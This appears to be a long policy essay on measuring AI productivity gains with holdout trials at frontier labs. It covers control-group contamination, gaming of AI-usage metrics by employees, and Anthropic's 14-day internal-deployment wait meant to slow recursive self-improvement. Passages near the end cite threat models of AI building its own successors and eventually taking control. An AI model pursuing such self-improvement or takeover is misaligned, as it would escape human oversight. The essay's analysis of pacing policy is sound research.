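According to METR, which had a researcher helping to run the trial, it cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and took four people's full attention for over a year. AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. A frontier lab could easily afford such a trial, but it couldn't isolate its researchers the way this trial isolated its participants. A researcher who can't send messages, post questions or sit near half of her colleagues can't do her normal job, so a trial at a lab would measure the effect of that isolation as well as the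 effect of losing AI.

Even close supervision may not keep a control group from using AI. Contractor and Reyes used proctors and software that looked for sudden blocks of text, and found almost no AI use in the control group. Yet the AI detector Pangram classified 12.8% of the control group's text as AI-generated, about half the share in the group that was allowed to use AI.

Contractor and Reyes suggest that the 12.8% reflects some mixture of hidden AI use, false alarms and students who naturally write like a chatbot. Hidden use may account for more of it than the proctors' reports indicate. Other researchers have found that Pangram's false-alarm rate is near zero, and Contractor and Reyes describe AI traces as minimal in essays that the students wrote a week later without AI. If the flags came mainly from students' natural style, those essays should have been flagged too. Some controls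 may have copied from the AI summaries in Google's search results. Proctors would have seen only students using Google, which the rules allowed.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A much larger group lost access to ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns (*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, 2023). Economists could compare Italy with countries that still had ChatGPT, although the ban wasn't randomized. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the productivity of software developers in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

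Some people seem to have got round the ban. Google searches in Italy for "VPN", a service that can make a computer appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and then returned to their old level. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, report that people shared guides online for getting access this way. GitHub Copilot, which also writes code, remained available throughout.

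The search data are weak evidence about developers, because they cover everyone in Italy who used Google. Some developers complained online about losing a tool they depended on, so the ban must have been an obstacle for at least some of them. But developers know how to use a VPN, and it would be surprising if none used one to get around the ban.

*Beyond Code* notes that people getting round the ban makes its estimated effect smaller. If a third of the developers who had relied on ChatGPT kept using it through a VPN, a ban that everyone obeyed would have cut productivity by about 8.7% / (2/3) = 13%. Nobody can do this calculation with real figures, because there was no reliable data on how many people used ChatGPT before the ban, let alone during it. A lab that blocked AI sites on its office network without recording use would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

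### What a frontier lab's logs would show

A frontier lab could monitor use of its own tools better than any of these researchers monitored ChatGPT use. Staff presumably have to log in to use the company's agents, so its servers can record who sent each request and how much work the agent did. The lab would almost certainly know if a control researcher forgot the rule and used her usual agent. On company laptops, the security team could also see visits to rival chatbots.

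Other kinds of AI use would leave a misleading record, or none:

- A control researcher could describe a bug to a chatbot on her own phone, using a personal account with the lab or one of its rivals. Rules about confidential code should deter some of this, but they also give anyone who does it another reason to keep quiet.
- She could ask a treated colleague to take a look at the bug. The colleague gives it to an agent, which fixes it in ten minutes, and the logs record this as legitimate use by someone in the treated group.
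- She could download the latest version of the lab's training library, which agents rewrote last week. She has broken no rule, so she would have nothing to confess in an amnesty, but AI has still helped her.
- If her job is to study the lab's newest model, she has to send it requests. The logs might show that she gave it 50 pieces of broken code, but not whether she was testing its ability to fix bugs or getting her own bugs fixed.

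The lab could try to estimate hidden use from the code that researchers produce, much as Cruces and colleagues did with text. It could look for large blocks of code that appear all at once, and check the method on treated researchers, whose logs show whether they really used AI. Suppose the method flags 70% of the treated researchers who used AI and 10% of those who didn't. If it flags 28% of controls, then:

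*share of controls who used AI = (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 30%*

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear if nobody had cheated, and the denominator corrects for users the method misses. The result is right only if controls who use AI leave the same traces as people who have permission. If they hide their use and the method flags only 40% of them, the true share of controls who used AI is (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 60%.

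That error would make the complier estimate too small. In the invented lab, 90% of treated researchers and 60% of controls used AI, the ITT estimate was 6 points, and the complier estimate was 20. If the lab believed that only 30% of controls had used AI, it would divide 6 by 0.6 and get 10 points, half the correct answer. Better logs of official tools wouldn't help, because the missing use happened outside those tools.

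### Who would break the rule

Researchers in the control group who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to cheat. Someone who expects it to save her 15 hours a week, with a deadline approaching, loses far more by following the rule than someone who expects to save one hour, and the penalty for getting caught is presumably the same for both. The developers in METR's study acted on similar reasoning when they held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use AI.

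People who have to work without AI may also overestimate what they are missing. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their scores on the later test. Students in the control group thought AI would have added 25 percentage points, about five times the effect the trial found. Students who had been allowed to use AI thought it had added about 4 points, which was close to the measured effect. Lab researchers have far more experience with AI than these students, so they may judge its benefits better, but METR's experienced developers still got the direction of the effect wrong.

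It's less clear that the people who break the rule are the ones AI helps most. Among the students who were allowed to use AI, how often they had used it before best predicted whether they used it, while perceived benefit had no significant association with use. In Argentina, the higher-education controls broke the rule slightly more often than the others (15% compared with 11%), although AI improved their group's scores less. They were also more likely to have used AI before. The difference in rule-breaking is small enough to be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people use AI out of habit.

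Almost everyone at a frontier lab is in the habit of using AI. Contamination there could easily exceed the 35% that Shen and Tamkin found among strangers doing a short task, unless the lab monitored its staff much more closely than most researchers would accept. And if habit drives much of the cheating, the lab can't assume that its always-takers gain more from AI than its compliers do.

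## Company rollouts and the morale of those left out

Researchers in the control group who don't use the withheld AI tool can still distort a trial if losing it changes how hard they work. That risk depends on how a company introduces AI. Alibaba randomly withheld an agent for 17 days, when few of its service workers had one and the agent could do little of their job. In early 2026, Microsoft let engineers decide whether to use coding agents. A mid-sized software company told everyone to double their output with AI. Neither Microsoft nor the software company had a holdout group, so they avoided the morale problems of one but gave up the best way to measure how much AI helped.

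### Alibaba's 17-day holdout

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a trial with 647 customer service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. From August 15 to 31, 2024, Alibaba gave 302 of them an AI agent and withheld it from the other 345. (The paper's summary statistics imply the reverse split, so one of them must be wrong.) On September 1, Alibaba began giving the agent to everyone.

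The agent chatted with customers about standard problems. Treated workers supervised those chats, took over when the agent got stuck or the customer got angry, and handled all other chats themselves. Control workers handled every chat themselves. Alibaba labeled chats as suitable or unsuitable for the agent in both groups, so Wang and colleagues could compare the groups on the same kinds of chats. They also had data from the two weeks before the trial, so they could compare how much each group changed.

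| Type of chat | Share of chats | Effect on length | Effect on customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the agent | 6% | −15% | −0.41 |
| Unsuitable for the agent | 94% | −2% | +0.09 |
| All | 100% | −3% | +0.06 (not significant) |

The paper reports slightly larger time savings because it treats differences in logarithms as percentages. The agent had no clear effect on how often customers came back with the same problem.

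About a third of the agent's chats needed no human help. These took roughly half as long as similar chats in the control group, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. The results were worst when an algorithm called in the worker only after the customer had become frustrated. Ratings in those chats fell by 0.93 points, and customers were more likely to come back.

Treated workers also got better ratings on chats the agent never touched, apparently because they switched away from those chats less often. A lab that measured only tasks done with AI would miss this kind of benefit.

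Alibaba normally paid workers per chat and multiplied the total by a quality bonus. For chats suitable for the agent, it paid by the number of chats, whether the agent or a person handled them. Treated workers therefore didn't lose pay when the agent did the work, and controls earned the same rate for doing it by hand.

The controls had little reason to feel left out. Taobao had about 38,000 service workers, and more than 99% of them didn't have the agent during the trial. The controls worked remotely and alone, so they weren't sitting beside colleagues who had it, and their wait was short. Alibaba also lost little by withholding the agent. Even if all 345 controls had worked every day, saving 3% of their time would have freed only about 180 days of work. The trial shows that a company will withhold AI when it has little to lose, but a frontier lab would have far more to lose.

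### Microsoft's comparison with people who never used the agents

Microsoft's engineers had two coding agents in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Microsoft limited Claude Code to certain divisions and individuals, but it didn't choose them by lottery.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, therefore had to construct a comparison:

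1. They selected engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5, when use inside Microsoft took off.
2. They sampled engineers who never used either agent, split them randomly into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day. (Merged pull requests are those that have become part of the product.)
3. Using 461 days of data from before January 5, they fitted a model that predicted the adopters' output from the output of the ten groups.
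4. They used the model to predict what the adopters would have produced without the agents over the next 115 days.

The estimated effect is that adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. Holidays and company-wide deadlines shouldn't affect this result much, because they change the output of both groups.

The weakness is that people chose whether to adopt, and some may have tried an agent in January because they were starting a big project. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues treated October 2025 as the rollout date and found a difference of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%). This is good evidence that the two groups weren't already diverging in the autumn, but it can't rule out a difference that began in January.

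The way the study chose non-users could also inflate the result. Engineers counted as non-users only if they avoided both agents until the end of April. Those who kept coding had four months to try an agent and drop out of the comparison group, but an engineer who moved into management in February would probably stay in that group while her output fell. This would make the prediction too low and the estimated gain too high. The October check might not detect this, because both groups included only engineers who had merged code in a four-week window before the rollout.

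Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared engineers with themselves. The same person merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with at least five. Differences between people can't explain this result, but engineers may use agents more in weeks when they have more code to write. Microsoft could have avoided most of these problems by randomly delaying access for some engineers.

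### A mandate to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement, which is 2.09 times as many.

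He and colleagues then compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and by about 46% at the amount of use the company had reached by April 2026. The 46% figure is less certain because productive developers also accumulate more AI use. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other methods ranged from 14% to 42%, and the lower ones weren't statistically significant at the usual threshold.

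The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But much of the extra work fell to reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, which doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

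The company didn't randomly exempt anyone from the mandate, and only 36 developers worked without AI after the last major model release in the study. Everyone also received the mandate on the same day, so He and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of other company-wide changes at the time. They conclude that AI multiplied output by between 1.5, if it caused none of the company-wide increase, and 2.09, if it caused all of it. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues.

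A randomized holdout group would have given a better estimate of what AI does for an individual developer, but it would still have missed effects that everyone shared. After the mandate, automated tools reviewed 82% of pull requests, whether or not the author used AI, so controls would have had that help too. They would also have had to review the extra code their colleagues with AI produced, which would have left less time for their own work and made AI look more useful than it was. To measure the effect on the whole company, researchers would need to compare it with other companies.

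### Staff who fake their AI use

When companies reward AI use, employees can fill the logs with pointless requests. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The company warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined those who kept missing it about 2% of average monthly pay.

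The mandate got people to try the assistant. Only 15% of employees had used it before, and another 31% tried it in the mandate's first month. But many did only the minimum. Among those who used it, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

The company later lowered the target to 100, and its branches adopted the change at different times. Gong and colleagues compared branches and estimated that the lower target cut use by 29 queries per employee per month. About 90% of the drop came from repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, which suggests that faking AI use had taken time away from real work. The timing wasn't random, though, because it depended on how each branch interpreted a memo from headquarters.

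Technology companies that measure AI use in tokens (word fragments) have had similar problems. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked tokens on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some employees responded by running AI on trivial tasks. Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that several employees worried that managers were looking at the counts anyway.

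Amazon closed one leaderboard in May 2026. In October, it told engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). A Microsoft engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* cared less about winning than about not looking like a low user. The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes of features that nobody planned to release.

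The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a reprinted New York Times column, reports that OpenAI also had a leaderboard and that one of its engineers processed 210 billion tokens in a week. All of that may have been useful work, but a token count can't show whether it was.

Fake use makes the complier estimate wrong because it changes the measured difference in take-up. If the invented lab's ten never-takers in the treated group send pointless requests to meet a target, measured take-up in that group rises from 90% to 100%, and the complier estimate falls from 6 / 0.3 = 20 to 6 / 0.4 = 15.

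Fake use by controls would push the complier estimate the other way. This could happen in an encouragement design, where controls have access too. If 15 of the 40 controls who don't use AI pretend to, apparent take-up among controls rises from 60% to 75% and the complier estimate doubles to 6 / 0.15 = 40. In both cases, the intent-to-treat estimate stays at 6 unless faking wastes enough time to lower output.

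A lab could reduce the problem by suspending AI targets and leaderboards during a trial. If the targets stayed in place, control researchers who followed the rules would look like the lab's worst performers. The lab could also check whether a sample of requests involved real work, as Gong and colleagues did.

### Discouraged controls and competitive controls

In *Quasi-Experimentation* (1979), a textbook on research design, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell named the two morale effects that can distort a trial's estimates. One is resentful demoralization, in which controls feel cheated or discouraged and perform worse. The other is compensatory rivalry, in which controls try harder to match the treated group.

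Suppose the invented lab cuts off its controls' access to AI completely. Treated researchers average 136 points, and controls would average 100 if their morale didn't change.

| Reaction of controls | Control output | Measured uplift in points | Measured uplift in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Demoralization lowers output by 10% | 90 | 46 | 51% |
| Rivalry raises output by 10% | 110 | 26 | 24% |

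AI does equally well in every row, but the measured percentage more than doubles between the last row and the one above it. The two reactions could also cancel out if half the controls sulk and half race, but the lab would have no way of knowing that they had.

A company introducing a new tool can look for these reactions by comparing controls' output with their earlier output. This works less well at a lab where controls were using AI until the trial began. If their average output falls from 136 to 90, the lab can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing the tool and how much from resentment.

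Recording working hours would let the lab correct for controls who work longer out of rivalry. If they raise their output from 100 points to 110 by working 10% longer, their output per hour hasn't changed. To check for discouragement, the lab could also track work in which AI makes little difference, such as interviewing job candidates, and see whether controls do it less well than before. Taobao's ordinary chats come close to this check, since both groups handled them by hand. Treated workers did slightly better on these chats, and discouragement among controls could have caused that gap. But few of the controls' colleagues had the agent, so it seems more likely that treated workers concentrated better.

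The control group would find it hard to sustain a rivalry with treated colleagues for two months, particularly if those colleagues pull far ahead. If the rivalry fades, measured uplift could grow during the trial even though the tools haven't improved.

Cook and Campbell also describe administrators who feel sorry for the control group and give it something extra. In a lab, a team lead might give control researchers priority access to computing power. That would raise their output and make AI look less useful, so the lab should track computing power as carefully as AI use.

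### Unequal access inside AI companies

There is little evidence about how staff at AI companies react when only some of them get the best tools. Most of it comes from secondhand reports of what anonymous employees told journalists. These reports are about which company's coding agent employees could use, not whether they could use AI at all.

According to Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*, which quotes Bloomberg, Google bars most employees from using rival tools such as Claude Code because of security concerns, though staff can request exceptions. Some Google DeepMind engineers have access to Claude. Particle.news' *Google's AI Tool Divide Exposes Tensions as Leaders Reject Lag Claim*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, describes frustration on teams that don't. Someone at Google proposed taking Claude away from everyone to solve the problem.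 Several DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave over the idea, according to Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026).

Amazon steered its engineers toward Kiro, its own coding tool, and restricted Claude Code. In an internal forum thread, about 1,500 employees endorsed formally adopting Claude Code, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) reports that engineers argued the restrictions were slowing them down. Amazon later widened access to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

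None of these reports measured whether people without the preferred tool worked less hard, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to journalists. Still, the strongest reaction came from DeepMind engineers who were at risk of losing a tool they already had, and a holdout at a lab would take away tools its control group already uses. Many of METR's developers were similarly reluctant to give up AI for even half of their tasks.

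Microsoft managed to take a popular tool away. In spring 2026, it announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code within about a month and should switch to Copilot CLI. But these engineers still had a good coding agent, and everyone affected was in the same position. A researcher in a control group would have no such agent and would work alongside colleagues who did.

Staff would notice who had the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers had more than three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week if over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it. Some of this may reflect similar people working together, but a control researcher on a team full of agent users would presumably be tempted to use agents too.

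### Patients who looked for the withheld drug

The AIDS drug trials of the 1980s are the best-known case of controls seeking out the treatment they were missing. The sociologist Steven Epstein, in *Impure Science* (1996), describes patients in trials of the drug AZT who had chemists analyze their capsules to see whether they were getting a placebo. Others pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some AZT. Researchers stopped the first placebo-controlled trial early, after 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died but only 1 of the 145 on AZT, as Fischl and colleagues reported in 1987. A lab researcher denied AI tools would be risking a slow few months rather than her life, so she would have much less reason, and much less moral justification, to break the rules. But breaking them would be far easier, and she would already know which group she was in. She would also be giving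 up something she already relied on, and her employer would be running the trial, which would make it harder to refuse openly.

### What a control researcher gives up, and what a lab could offer

Controls' most immediate worry is probably their next performance review. A researcher who finishes three experiments while her treated colleagues finish five may get a worse rating, even if her manager knows about the trial. The lab could ignore the trial period in reviews or carry over previous ratings. It should treat both groups the same way, because removing the pressure only from controls might lower their effort and inflate the measured uplift. Ranking controls against one another would be fairer than ranking them against treated colleagues, but it would reward controls who secretly used AI.

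Authorship is harder to protect. If a control researcher is working on similar ideas to a treated colleague with twenty agents, the colleague may well get a result first, and the lab can't credit the control researcher with a discovery she didn't make. The lab could reduce this risk by agreeing who owns which project before the lottery, and by putting people who work on the same problem in the same group. Grouping them would make the estimate less precise, because there would be fewer independent units to randomize.

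She would also lose practice. He and colleagues found that developers' gains grew as they used AI more, so two months away could leave her behind when she got her tools back, especially if the lab had released a new agent by then. The lab could offer training and early access to the next tool afterward. But she might also recover some coding skills that had lapsed while agents did the work, which could make her better at checking what they produce.

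A short trial would probably have little effect on a control researcher's job prospects, since few employers would care about two months without AI. But low use can look bad inside a company. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, says in The Star that at large technology companies it is becoming "a career risk to not use AI at an accelerated pace". He and colleagues note that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. A lab should therefore keep a written record that a control researcher's low use was part of a trial, and make sure managers see it before they decide on promotions or layoffs.

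The lab could also pay the controls. The median respondent to METR's survey would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools. If researchers earn $30,000 a month, paying 100 controls that share would cost about $1.7 million over two months, which is little for a frontier lab. But about half of the respondents would have wanted more, and the heaviest agent users might refuse any reasonable offer. The payment should be fixed, since a bonus for results would encourage rivalry and cheating.

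## Anthropic's 14-day wait and the competitive cost of withholding

A frontier lab could easily afford to pay its control researchers, but it might care more about the research they wouldn't get done while its rivals kept working at full speed. The best public evidence on how much delay a lab will accept is Anthropic's announcement on November 30, 2026 that it would keep each of its most advanced new models out of part of its own research for two weeks. By the available estimates, that policy could slow Anthropic several times as much as a small holdout would.

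### What Anthropic committed to

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promises that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". He calls this an experiment, and its purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor without human help, and the successor could then do the same. Waiting before using each model to build the next one would limit how quickly this cycle could repeat.

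Amodei also wants a law requiring a longer wait from every frontier company. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, treats the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the pressure Anthropic faces from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

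Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others off the teams that build its models. Anthropic had also withheld an earlier frontier model from full internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

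So Anthropic can restrict its staff's use of a model, and it will give up some speed for a reason it finds good enough. But the 14-day wait isn't a holdout trial, because it covers all capabilities research at once and leaves no capabilities researchers with the new model as a comparison group. Researchers also keep their older models, so they lose only the latest improvement. And Anthropic wants the slowdown, whereas a lab running a holdout would accept it to get an estimate.

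The limits on the earlier model may have come closer to creating a control group. Brinton writes in *If it's not safe for the public* that METR's assessment dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them, which suggests that some employees get new models before others. But unless Anthropic chooses the early users by lottery, they probably differ from other employees in ways that affect their output.

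### What a before-and-after comparison could show

Anthropic could compare its researchers' output during the 14 days with their output just afterward. If they completed 10% more experiments once they had the new model, the model might be the reason. The company could repeat the comparison each time it trains a frontier model, and it wouldn't have to extend the wait to do so.

At best, this would measure how much the new model adds to the old one, as METR's pilot on a fixed research task did. If the old model doubles a researcher's output and the new one multiplies it by 2.2, the comparison gives a gain of 10%, which leaves out the doubling from the old model.

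Even the 10% would be hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab's output varies by about 10% from one fortnight to the next for reasons unrelated to the model, such as holidays or a broken computing cluster. The difference between two fortnights then has a standard error of about 14 percentage points (10 × √2). Anthropic would have to average over eight frontier models to reduce it to 5 points. Studying more researchers wouldn't help, because a broken cluster affects all of them at once. A control group working in the same fortnight would cancel out most of this noise.

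Averaging over more models would not remove every error. The wait always begins at the end of a training run, when computing power becomes free for other experiments and some staff turn to testing and release. A researcher who knows that a stronger model will arrive in nine days may save her hardest jobs for it, lowering output before the switch and raising it afterward. Many experiments last longer than two weeks, so results from the new model's first two weeks will include work done with the old one. The first comparison would also coincide with the transfer of more than 100 people out of model-building teams.

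METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is also a before-and-after comparison. Even with about a year of data after the change, it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls from about twice the old pace to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other labs.

### Where capabilities work ends

Anthropic can use the new model for other purposes during the 14 days, such as safety research. Some researchers will therefore have access to a tool they mustn't use for certain jobs, which makes contamination easy.

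Honest researchers may also find it hard to tell which jobs the rule covers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how much of their computing power goes to capabilities work. They count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but admit they can't define the category precisely. Anthropic's rule instead depends on the aim of the research. Suppose an alignment researcher uses the new model to filter examples of deception out of the training data, and the cleaner data also makes the next model better at coding. She has followed Anthropic's rule as worded, but by Dean and Larsen's definition she has used the new model for capabilities work.

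Dean and Larsen would have companies log and label every computing job and let an auditor check the labels. They think a strong version could limit errors to about 6%, even if a company was trying to cheat. In one of their example disclosures, capabilities research takes 64% of computing power and other research 4%. Relabeling a sixteenth of the capabilities work would double the smaller category, and an auditor would probably notice. But one suggestion from the new model about why a training run keeps failing uses almost no computing power and might save a team a week. If such leaks are common, researchers will get more done in the 14 days than they would have without the model, and the model will look less useful than it is.

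It is also unclear when the 14 days should start. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, points out that a waiting period could begin with the first checkpoint (a saved copy of a model during training), the last one, or any that closely resembles the model staff will eventually use. If it starts early enough to overlap with testing the company would have done anyway, it may add almost no delay. The post suggests banning all internal use except safety testing until a set number of days after the company files a fingerprint of the checkpoint with an auditor. This would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's rule because nobody would have to separate capabilities work from ordinary use, but staff outside capabilities research would also have to wait for the model.

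### How much delay the wait might cause

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modeled how much waiting periods would delay two milestones (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches top humans at AI research and fully automates it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

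*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's takeoff model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

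Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 14-day wait, he assumes the company keeps it up throughout takeoff, the period when AI research is speeding up toward these milestones. For the longer wait, he assumes it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement, which he calls generous. A company that waited only after its biggest training runs would lose less time. The last column comes from the same group's modeling, so it isn't independent support for the other two. All the figures depend on a forecast that AI will probably fully automate AI research during 2027.

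Research doesn't stop during a wait. Gould and Bostock explain that it continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If a new model makes research *v* times as fast as the previous one did, then going without it for W days costs:

*delay per model = W × (v − 1)/v*

With an invented *v* of 1.2, a 14-day wait sets a lab back 2.3 days per model, or 14 days over six models. The total can exceed 14 days because each new model has its own wait. Later waits may also cause longer delays if each model is by then a bigger improvement on the last.

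The six-week postponement of pretraining is longer than the 14-day wait, but Lifland's model gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

### Critics who want a longer wait

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. If the company made no progress during each wait, the policy would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He chose these assumptions to favor Amodei and still finds the result hopelessly inadequate. By the formula above, six waits would add up to 84 days of delay only if the older models were useless, so the real delay should be shorter.

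Gould and Bostock judge the wait against Amodei's own argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In their model, even a 60-day wait gains only about four months. Lifland is more favorable, calling the 14-day commitment non-negligible. He thinks it is useful practice, but believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had tentatively suggested that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

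Commentators also disagree about what kind of restriction to impose. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a company to keep a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model shouldn't trust that model to build the next one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo weigh a cap on the computing power for capabilities research against rules that make companies use older models. They think the cap is about as good or slightly better, partly because it slows research immediately, though they would ideally have both.

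If these critics are right about the danger, the delay from a holdout would be an advantage, though labs presumably disagree.

### The argument from competition

The opposite objection to withholding is that a lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Anthropic has long used a version of this argument to justify building frontier models at all. Lawfare quotes its view that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei adds that a leading company has more influence over the rest of the industry, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. A careful lab that fell behind would lose some of that influence, while its less careful rivals would move just as fast as before.

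Labs are close enough together that falling behind is a real worry. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Patel expects that labs would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling more of what they have today. He also points out that the same lead in days becomes a bigger gap in capabilities as progress speeds up.

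One reply is that a lab can influence others without being first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Amodei concedes a company in second place can still pull others toward better practices, though less powerfully. Amodei also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab that races to set an example may therefore cause some of the danger it hopes to reduce.

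Parrack (2026) responds to the worry about China in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. By his estimate, a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, it could slow down considerably and still keep up. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace could prevent setbacks like OpenAI's failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release, which delayed the company by weeks to months.

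That doesn't help Anthropic much against an American rival with similar amounts of computing power. A law that made every US company wait would help, which is probably one reason Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days if everyone waits but only 14 if Anthropic waits on its own.

The argument deserves more weight when the delay is longer. Suppose a lab thinks it could reach some important milestone anywhere from 90 days before its closest rival to 90 days after, with every gap equally likely. A 28-day delay, which is the modeled delay to TED-AI from a 14-day wait, would have a 28/180 chance, or about 16%, of making the lab lose first place. With a 3-day delay, the chance would be 3/180, or less than 2%. A lab could reasonably refuse a 28-day delay but accept a 3-day one.

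Investors may also be more tolerant of delays than labs fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. This is weak evidence, because it is one morning's price and the essay contained a lot of other news, but shareholders evidently didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

### What a holdout would cost

A lab can estimate the delay from a holdout with a little algebra. Let a researcher without AI tools work at speed 1 and a researcher with them at speed *u*. If a share *h* of researchers goes without the tools for T days, the lab's average speed falls from *u* to (1 − *h*)*u* + *h*, a drop of *h*(*u* − 1). Over the whole trial, the lab does T × *h*(*u* − 1) less work. Once everyone has the tools again, it makes up the shortfall at a speed of *u*, which takes:

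*delay = T × h(u − 1)/u*

With 10% of researchers in a 90-day holdout, the delay is 3 days if *u* is 1.5 and 4.5 days if *u* is 2. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues say this implies a speed-up of about 1.7, which would make the delay 3.7 days.

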